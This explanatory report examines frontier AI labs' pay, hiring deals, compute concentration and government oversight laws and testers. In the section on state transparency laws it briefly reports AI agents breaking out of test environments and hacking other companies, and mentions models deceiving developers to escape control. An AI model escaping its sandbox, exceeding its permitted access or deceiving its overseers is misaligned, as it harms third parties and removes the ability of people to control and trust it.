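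Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Dividing the monthly spending by the average monthly cost per employee gives a staff of about 5,300, each costing nearly $1.3 million a year. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) put Anthropic's staff at 300 in late 2023.

The $1.7 billion was about 10% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter and 17% of its compute bill. OpenAI's share awards alone equalled 46.2% of its revenue in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* compares this with 14.6% at Google and 5.9% at Facebook before they went public. OpenAI pays for these awards largely by diluting its other shareholders, so they use much less cash than 46.2% of revenue.

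Figures for Meta's offers are much less reliable. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was describing a competitor, and a Meta executive disputed his account. Two months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had made Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, an offer worth up to $1.5 billion. That figure assumed the highest possible bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price, and Meta called the newspaper's description of the offer inaccurate.

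Kabir writes that Meta recruited a researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. The researcher seems to be Andrew Tulloch, who turned that offer down. He joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). In September 2026 he announced that he was leaving, after waiting for Meta to launch its Muse models, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*.

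### Are the stars worth it?

Schneier and Sanders argue that companies overpay for individuals even though teams do the most important work. They cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011, which found that larger teams had more impact, even after accounting for self-citation. AlphaFold, a company's protein-structure model, also depended on a large team and decades of shared data. They conclude that money is better spent on building strong institutions than on betting on any one person.

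The evidence supports the claim about teams better than the claim about pay. Companies usually put the stars they hire into teams, and one member can still make a big difference to a team's performance. The $250 million offer comes to $62.5 million a year, which is less than 0.05% of Meta's expected capital expenditure in 2026. A researcher who made the equipment Meta buys even 0.05% more productive would cover the cost.

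It is hard to know in advance who will do that, and whether cheaper colleagues would have found the same improvement. Competitive bidding makes overpayment more likely. When several companies estimate a researcher's value, the one with the highest estimate usually makes the highest offer, and the highest of several estimates is likely to be too high. Meta could also lose the benefit if a star left for a rival after a year.

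### Hiring a start-up's staff without buying it

In a hiring deal, a large company first offers jobs to a start-up's founders and the employees it wants most. It then pays the start-up for a licence, normally non-exclusive, to use its technology. The start-up passes much of the money to its investors, who might otherwise object to losing the people they had backed. The remaining staff keep the company, its product and sometimes some cash. Schneier and Sanders call these deals "reverse-acquihires".

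| Start-up | Hiring company | Reported payment | Who moved | What happened to the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Two of three founders and most of about 70 staff | New managers turned to selling AI to businesses |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | It kept running its chatbots |
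| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Two founders and about 40 of 250 staff | Cognition, another start-up, bought the rest within days |

About $620 million of Microsoft's payment to Inflection was for the licence, and most of the rest was for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google until 2021, and Shazeer co-invented the transformer. Google's payment for Windsurf comes to about $60 million for each person it hired, although investors reportedly got around half of the payment.

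In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its own AI work.

The hiring company gets the people it wants within days, without taking on the start-up's other staff, offices and debts. It may also hope to avoid a merger review, though some competition authorities have examined such deals anyway. Employees who aren't chosen carry more of the risk, because they may have accepted lower pay for shares in a company that has just lost its founders. Windsurf's remaining staff did better than they might have, because Cognition gave all of them a share of the proceeds.

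### What stops researchers from leaving

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for a set time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, enforces almost none of these clauses. Since 2024 it has also applied this rule to contracts signed in other states. A researcher can therefore leave one lab and join another within days. In August 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two other co-founders of Thinking Machines, left OpenAI, Zoph for Google and Metz for Meta.

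Other places give employers more power. The FTC adopted a nationwide ban on non-competes in April 2024, but a Texas court blocked it that August and the agency stopped defending it in September 2025. British courts can enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable. Google DeepMind reportedly used non-competes of six to twelve months for some of its British staff and kept paying them during that time. British contracts also commonly require one to three months' notice, while most American employees can leave at once. Even in California, a researcher can't take confidential files to the next job.

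Unvested shares are probably a stronger restraint than any of these rules. In the earlier example, the researcher who joined Anthropic in March 2025 would have given up about $19 million by leaving in May 2026. A rival can offer its own shares to cover the loss, but a university can't. Once the shares have vested, they may make it easier to move to a university, because someone with $25 million can afford to live on a professor's salary.

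Rijo reports that Anthropic also cancels employees' Class E shares if they join a competitor. The shares carry no right to profits, so these employees lose no money, but they lose their vote in any attempt to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Some of them may have left because they disagreed with how Anthropic was run.

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the rule after journalists reported it, and said it had never taken anyone's vested shares. While the rule lasted, the people best placed to tell a government about problems inside the company risked losing a very large sum by speaking openly.

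### What universities can offer

Many public universities set salaries by rank and length of service, with limited room for exceptions. Grants don't help much, because the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides most federal money for basic computer science at universities, normally pays for no more than two months of a professor's salary a year. The Becker Friedman Institute notes that flat academic pay and rising company offers put pressure on budgets that depend on teaching income and grants. A university that found another $1.5 million a year for one star researcher could instead use it to support more than 30 doctoral students at $40,000 each.

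National programmes also pay much less than companies. An older article by the research policy group SSTI reports that Canada spent about $210 million a year on more than 2,000 university research chairs, or roughly $105,000 each. More than 30% of the holders came from abroad, which suggests that even modest funding can attract good researchers when the alternative is another university.

Outside work lets a professor earn more without costing the university anything. Many American universities allow one day of consulting a week. At the $1.94 million rate, working one day in five would bring in $388,000 a year, almost doubling the pay of an academic at the top-1% threshold. Universities also grant leave, often for a year or two, and allow joint appointments. Yann LeCun kept his professorship at New York University throughout his 12 years at Facebook and Meta.

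Such arrangements can also bind professors to secrecy. The best-qualified advisers available to a government may have confidentiality agreements with a company it wants to examine. Universities can require staff to disclose outside income, which reveals the conflict to the government but doesn't remove it.

Schneier and Sanders want universities to stop competing on top salaries. They propose raising pay for doctoral students and postdocs, limiting pay rises for prominent professors, and counting free software and advice to governments towards promotion. Higher pay for junior researchers seems likely to help, because young people leave most often and the gap between company and university pay is much smaller for an average researcher than for a star. Limiting senior pay could make it even harder to keep the few professors whose departure harms teaching most.

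### Research cuts and visa fees in the United States

American universities have also become less secure places to work. The NSF cancelled more than 1,500 grants in the spring of 2025, and the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half, though Congress rejected most of the cut. In a poll by the journal Nature that March, about 75% of more than 1,600 scientists said they were considering leaving the country. The poll covered only readers who chose to answer, and it asked about leaving the United States, not universities. Many people who consider moving also never do. The cuts may well have pushed some AI researchers towards companies, but there is no good estimate of how many.

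In September 2025 the US government introduced a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, for many new H-1B visas, which universities and companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee is small compared with the average OpenAI share award, but it is more than most universities pay a postdoc in a year. Foreign students already in the country can generally switch to an H-1B without the fee, so it hurts universities most when they recruit directly from abroad.

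American universities also enrolled 17% fewer new international students in autumn 2025, according to the Institute of International Education. More than half of AI researchers in American industry were born abroad, and many came as students, so companies may eventually have fewer people to recruit too.

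## How computing power, money and researchers reinforce one another

Frontier labs can outbid universities for researchers because they have so much money, and investors supply much of that money because the labs already have good researchers and a lot of compute. If each of these inputs helps a lab obtain the others, the gap between the leading labs and everyone else could keep growing.

In the proposed loop, money lets a lab reserve compute, compute attracts researchers, researchers use it to produce better models, and better models bring in the revenue and investment that pay for more compute. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this a "cumulative advantage", and Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a similar cycle. Neither work tests the loop as a whole, and the evidence is much stronger for some links than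 for others.

### Money, compute and recruitment

The link from money to compute is the best documented, because contracts record what the labs have promised to pay. Purchases have also followed revenue closely. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April, the company signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier.

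Even with more money, chip production can't expand quickly. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) identifies specialised memory as perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. When chips are scarce, a lab gets more compute partly by outbidding other customers. Hourly GPU prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes. Smaller developers and universities had to pay the higher prices too.

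Evidence that compute attracts researchers is much thinner. Mark Zuckerberg evidently thought it would, since he promised recruits that Meta's new lab would have "industry-leading levels of compute". But he also offered enormous pay, and nobody has separated its effect from that of compute. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The survey doesn't explain why any academics left, however. The founders of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab left OpenAI for start-ups with far less compute.

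### How much compute explains

The third link has been easier to measure, at least for compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, after correcting for lucky guesses. They converted each score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and fitted this equation:

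- log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training operations) + date effect + developer effect + model effect

Ten times as much training compute therefore adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 95% only to 97.7%.

Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model from the start of the study period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and training compute rose about 5,000-fold.

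| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Better methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's general efficiency compared with Meta's | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | +2.5 |

Overall, they attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The GPT-4.5 figure relies on an outside estimate of the model's training compute, but compute remained the main factor when they dropped all such estimates. A bigger limitation is that they excluded reasoning models, which do extra computation before answering and have since become standard. When they added the ten they had data for, frontier progress appeared somewhat less dependent on training compute.

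The equation has no term for researchers, but their work contributes to the date, developer and model effects. It also contributes to the compute term, because running a training job 5,000 times larger takes skilled engineers. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. Some of that gap probably reflects the models' different purposes, but much of it could be due to skill and luck.

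### When a better model pays

Anthropic's growth is good evidence for the last link, since it came from demand for coding and other agents, and Anthropic was among the leaders in both. A good model doesn't always bring in that much money. *Inside the AI Index*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Yet Quartz, citing the same research, reports that American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion of private investment, against $12.4 billion for Chinese ones. The Chinese figure excludes state funds, which have put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies since 2000.

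Google and Meta depend less on this cycle because their advertising profits let them keep developing frontier AI after a failure that might ruin an independent lab.

### Who owns the machines

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Together with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, it owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

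The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. It also excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. A newer Epoch AI dataset, described in *AI chips*, uses customs records to estimate where chips ended up. It puts China's share since 2022 at about 10%, compared with 72% for the United States.

Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers and found that the private share of their total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The share belonging to governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15% over the same period. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing power. Governments disclose more than companies do, so the true private share may be higher.

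The performance of the leading public machines also grew, by a factor of 1.9 a year, but that of the leading private machines grew by a factor of 2.7. At those rates, the ratio of private to public performance would increase about eightfold in six years. By March 2025, the largest known public system, El Capitan in California, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

Model counts show a similar change. Industry produced over 90% of the notable models counted in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and Allen and Taufer note that Epoch AI found none from academia in 2024. Deciding which models are notable requires judgement, and the totals vary between sources. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025, while Quartz reports 50 and 30. A simple count also gives a small specialised model the same weight as a frontier one.

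### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares:

- HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ², with each share s in per cent

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which gives large companies more weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of 100 equal companies scores 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

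Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five leading labs used at the end of 2025 give the following result:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
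| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

The result of 2,219 is above the threshold, but most of that score comes from leaving out everyone except the five labs, since any five companies measured on their own score at least 2,000. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the time. The five labs had 38% of that total and would add only about 325 to an index covering all of it. Leaving out other owners of computing power affects the result much more than the uncertainty about Google DeepMind, because using the top of its range would raise the index only to about 2,450.

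The index also treats the labs as separate, although they share suppliers and Google owns part of Anthropic. Chip ownership scores at least 1,150, even if the four hyperscalers other than Google hold equal shares of their combined 46%. Chip design is far more concentrated. NVIDIA designed over 66% of the computing capacity in use, which alone adds more than 4,300 to the score for chip design. A government worried about dependence on a single company might therefore start with chips rather than labs.

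### Newcomers and leaders that slipped

DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and Chinese and American models have traded first place several times since. Chinese developers did this with much less compute. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. This is strong evidence that a developer can get close to the frontier without having the most compute.

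A small difference in scores can still reflect a large difference in compute. On a test that behaved like MMLU-Pro, a developer scoring 95% would need about ten times as much training compute to gain another 2.7 points, if it changed nothing else. Rankings based on other tests may behave differently, so this doesn't show how far behind Chinese developers are.

Matching older, much weaker models now takes far less compute. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15% on their test fell 50-fold among major developers, and close to 8,000-fold when small developers were included. That score was far below the frontier even then, so the compute needed for higher scores may have fallen less. Over the same period, the compute behind the best model rose 5,000-fold. These results therefore don't show that it is getting cheaper to enter near the frontier, which keeps moving. Mertens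 and colleagues expect developers without superior access to compute to fall behind at the frontier.

Two newcomers have joined the leaders anyway, but both needed billions of dollars in outside funding before their models brought in much revenue. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025. xAI, founded in 2023, owned the largest known AI supercomputer by March 2025, with hardware worth an estimated $7 billion. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab had famous founders and very large first funding rounds, but neither is among the five labs with the most compute.

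xAI's later history suggests that compute isn't enough either. In 2026 it agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. A lab with enough demand for its own models would have had less reason to do that. Microsoft and Amazon own huge numbers of chips, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* judges their in-house labs much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. Meta itself owned more compute than OpenAI rented at the end of 2025, although much of it chose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, and it was still spending heavily to catch up.

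Google lost its lead despite having nearly everything the loop requires. Its researchers invented the transformer and it had its own chips, but OpenAI released ChatGPT first, in 2022. Google has since returned to the leading group, which few companies could have afforded to do. The loop seems to help rich companies stay in contention more than it determines which of them leads.

### What could weaken the loop

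Cheaper training does not by itself help followers catch up, because leaders can use the same methods. If one lab has ten times as much compute as another and both learn to train twice as efficiently, the first still has a tenfold advantage. Followers gain more when customers need only a fixed level of quality. A company that wants software to sort its invoices may not pay extra for a model that can also do research.

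Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, let businesses avoid the cost of training. Epoch AI thinks demand for them may be surging, which could take revenue from the leading labs. But these models still need chips to run, so they are less of a threat to the hyperscalers that own most of the chips.

Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs. In Mertens and colleagues' comparison, methods shared across the field contributed more than twice as much as OpenAI's advantage over Meta. But staff who know the most valuable secrets often move to another rich lab, so their knowledge may reach a competitor long before a university.

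The leading companies may also run out of compute to buy. If OpenAI and Anthropic used 20% of the world's supply and their share grew by a third each year, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, their growth would have to slow unless chip production sped up. This slowdown would give their competitors more time to catch up, although they might find few chips left to rent.

AI systems that do research could have a larger effect than any of these, in either direction. They could reduce the need for scarce researchers, since a start-up that can't afford to give each employee $1.5 million in shares could rent these systems by the hour instead. But they could also let companies use computing power to do the work of research staff, which would favour whoever has the most chips.

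Suppose that one AI researcher needs ten H100-equivalents. A start-up with 1,000 H100-equivalents could run 50 AI researchers on half of them and keep the rest for experiments. With the same split, OpenAI could run about 87,000 on the compute it had at the end of 2025. If the start-up also employed 20 human researchers and OpenAI employed 2,000, the start-up would have 70 researchers in total and OpenAI about 89,000. The ratio of OpenAI's research staff to the start-up's would have risen from 100:1 to about 1,270:1, even though the start-up's team had more than tripled.

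Much depends on how useful the extra researchers are. If 87,000 researchers mostly repeated one another's work, the start-up's 50 might find many of the best ideas. But testing ideas already takes up much of a lab's research compute, so a lab with few chips could end up with more ideas than it can test.

There is a little evidence from other sciences that AI and large computers work best together. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) estimated that papers using both had a 16% chance of introducing a term that later papers reused, compared with about 5% for papers using neither. They couldn't show that the computers caused the difference, because stronger research groups may get better computers.

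The start-up in the example also needs access to an AI model that is good at research. If the leading labs sell their best models, or others publish close equivalents, small teams could gain a lot. If a lab keeps its best model for its own research, it could have both the most compute and the most capable researchers, and outsiders might not know how far ahead it is.

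## What governments can find out about frontier labs

To judge the risks a frontier lab is taking, an overseer needs to know what the lab is training, whose machines it uses, how its models perform in tests and who controls the lab. A government that owned the machines and employed the researchers could ask its own staff, but one overseeing private labs has to rely on disclosure laws, the labs' cooperation and what companies tell their shareholders.

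| What an overseer needs to know | Who has the evidence | What a government can get |
|---|---|---|
| What the lab is training | The lab | Notice of large models under EU law, and summaries of the risks of internal use under some state laws |
| Whose machines it uses | The lab, its cloud providers and their landlords | Some names and contract totals, if the companies are listed |
| How its models perform in tests | The lab and any testers it lets in | Published summaries, and fuller results if the lab cooperates or EU officials demand access |
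| Who controls it | Founders, directors and shareholders | Voting terms of listed companies, and the main owners of private ones in New York |

### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Anthropic produced the fullest public account of a frontier lab because it wanted to sell shares. No AI law required it to name its cloud suppliers, disclose what it must pay them or explain how its founders control shareholder votes. Rijo counts 33 exhibits in Anthropic's first filing, including two agreements that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities.

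Anthropic also had to explain how it expects to make money. Mowshowitz describes the core of its plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This matters to any government worried about AI improving itself without human direction.

Companies write prospectuses carefully because investors can sue over false statements in them. But the US securities regulator, the SEC, doesn't vouch for their accuracy. Anthropic had to print the standard warning that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

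Securities law also deals only with risks to investors. Anthropic's SEC filing has 90 pages on risks, including "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that these pages cover AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but not to everyone else. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document on risks to the public, explaining who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Some of the harms Chakravorti mentions came from systems Anthropic didn't build, such as a Dutch algorithm that wrongly flagged people for fraud, so Anthropic's document wouldn't cover them.

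### Comparing Anthropic's filings with its partners'

Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its suppliers, investors and landlords filed with the SEC in 2026, and found 18 relationships. Both sides named each other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Only Anthropic named the other party in eight, and only the other party named Anthropic in four. Neither named the other in the remaining two. One of those is with CoreWeave, which disclosed its Anthropic contract in press releases and an investor presentation.

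Suppliers were more likely to name Anthropic if its contract was large compared with their own revenue.

| Supplier | Yearly value of Anthropic's commitment, as a share of the supplier's revenue | How the supplier refers to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale | About 2,300% | By name |
| SpaceX | 63% | By name in its prospectus, but "Customer B" in its quarterly report |
| Akamai | 39% | By name |
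| Broadcom | 39% | By name in April, but "our customer" in its quarterly report |
| Alphabet | 4.1% | "A private company" |
| Microsoft | 2.1% | Not by name |
| Amazon | 1.5% | By name |

The Amazon figure fits the known contract, since $11 billion a year is about 1.5% of Amazon's 2025 revenue of roughly $717 billion.

This pattern makes sense under securities law, where disclosure depends on whether a contract matters to the supplier's own shareholders. But an AI regulator would have different priorities. Akamai named Anthropic and Alphabet didn't, even though Google's contract is worth about ten times as much a year.

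Companies can also report the same item differently. On 30 September, Amazon valued its convertible loans to Anthropic at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because a borrower's valuation reflects its own credit risk, but Cape Fear Advisors found no explanation for a gap this large.

### Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the results of related safety tests, and the location and size of very large computing clusters. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the main American reporting rules now come from the states.

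California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the prices in the earlier example, a training run of that size would cost about $140 million. Developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was over $500 million in the previous year are classed as "large" and have extra duties.

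| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers |
| Public report with each new model | All covered developers, with risk assessments from large ones | The same |
| Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers, usually every three months | Large developers, every three months |
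| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Statement of ownership | None | Large developers, every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The comparison draws on Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and, for California's deadlines, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

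Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The law will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's July 2026 summary. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed a requirement for outside auditors from New York's bill. Until the Illinois audits begin, states mostly have to trust what developers tell them.

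Because of the revenue threshold, a lab with a lot of money but no product, such as Safe Superintelligence, could train a very large model and owe New York only incident reports until it released the model. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, covering mainly deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers to escape control. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, notes that several companies' AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. A developer might not have to report a case like that if nobody was hurt.

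Neither California nor New York requires a lab to disclose whose computers it used to train a model. New York does require disclosure of ownership, but while a private developer must name everyone with a stake of at least 5%, a publicly traded one must name only those with at least 50%. OpenAI would therefore have to name Microsoft, but Anthropic, under the threshold for traded companies, wouldn't have to name Amazon or Google, though its prospectus provides that information.

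The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic spent $1 million on compute about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity or a lawsuit over misleading investors would probably worry the company more than a fine.

New York is still building the office that will read the reports. Its first full-time employee, announced in September 2026, is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. A charge on large developers will fund the office. The state's attorney general also announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.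 Smaller states would then not have to collect the same information themselves, but they would still need people who could interpret it.

The state laws may not last. In December 2025, Trump ordered the creation of a federal task force to challenge state AI rules, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would override many of them and add federal rules for frontier models.

### What happens if a lab refuses a test

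The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests some models before release. Its staff might check whether a model can break into a simulated computer network or help someone make a dangerous virus, and then tell the lab what they found. The lab chooses which version to share, when, and for how long.

Neither the UK institute nor its American counterpart can force a lab to take part. If a lab refuses, they can test the model after release, like any other customer, or make the refusal public. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before giving it to the UK institute, which had no power to delay the release. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking a safety pledge.

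The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts its work with car safety, where government researchers crash cars themselves, publish the results and set national standards. In September 2026, Trump instead asked AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact and carry out "tremendous self-policing". His administration hasn't explained how it will check whether they do.

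CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Supporters think the move could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could be right, but outsiders can't check for political interference if CAISI publishes nothing.

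The European Union has stronger legal powers. Its AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to a model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion for Alphabet. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, but it must still obey the Act if it sells such models in Europe.

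### Public budgets and private pay

Government testers have much less money than the labs.

| Organisation | Yearly budget or staff cost | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million budget | Most US civil service salaries can't exceed about $200,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million budget | £65,000 to £145,000 advertised for technical posts in 2025 |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | Basic pay for many technical posts starts at about €4,000 a month |
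| Anthropic | About $6.8 billion in staff costs, at its third-quarter 2026 rate | Average cost of about $1.3 million per employee |
| OpenAI's UK company | £255 million in wages and share awards in 2025 | Average cost of £2.3 million per employee |

CAISI's whole budget would cover about eight Anthropic employees at the company's average cost. OpenAI's average cost per employee in London is nearly 16 times the top salary advertised by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute still had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, including former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some experts will accept much lower pay for public work. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on other parts of AI policy.

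Congress is considering more money for CAISSI. In June a House committee approved a bill that would allow $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because he couldn't yet say how much CAISSI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a limit on how many technical experts it can hire. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISSI more support, so at least one lab seems to think a competent tester would help it, or at least be better than the alternatives.

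CAISSI also gets help from companies. Through a partnership with CAISSI, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. CAISSI needs enough experts of its own to check the benchmark, though Meta's stake doesn't make it wrong.

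### People who move between labs and governments

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People like them can recognise a weak test or a misleading answer because they have built similar systems.

Others have gone from government to the labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, signed a testing agreement with Anthropic while in office and joined the company in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the UK institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. Neither case is evidence of wrongdoing, but current officials can see that a lab might one day offer them a job.

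Studies of officials at other agencies who later took private-sector jobs have found both favouritism and tougher enforcement. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more strictly, perhaps to show their skill. AI testers could respond to either incentive, and too few have changed jobs for a reliable study. Required breaks between jobs might reduce the risk of favouritism but would make it harder for governments to recruit.

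### Researchers who need the labs' permission

Independent researchers could make up for some of the government's lack of staff. They can test a released model as paying customers, but they usually can't see its parameters or training data, and the company can change the model or close their accounts. In 2024 more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies not to suspend or sue researchers for testing their models in good faith. Open-weight models are easier to study because anyone can examine a copy.

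Marciniak warns that free cloud credits can steer academics towards topics that suit a provider's platform and make their results harder to reproduce. The argument is plausible, but Marciniak bases it on a review of earlier work and doesn't measure how often this happens. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and concentrate on judging whether research is trustworthy. But they also find that universities have growing difficulty examining private models, which are hard to judge without good access.

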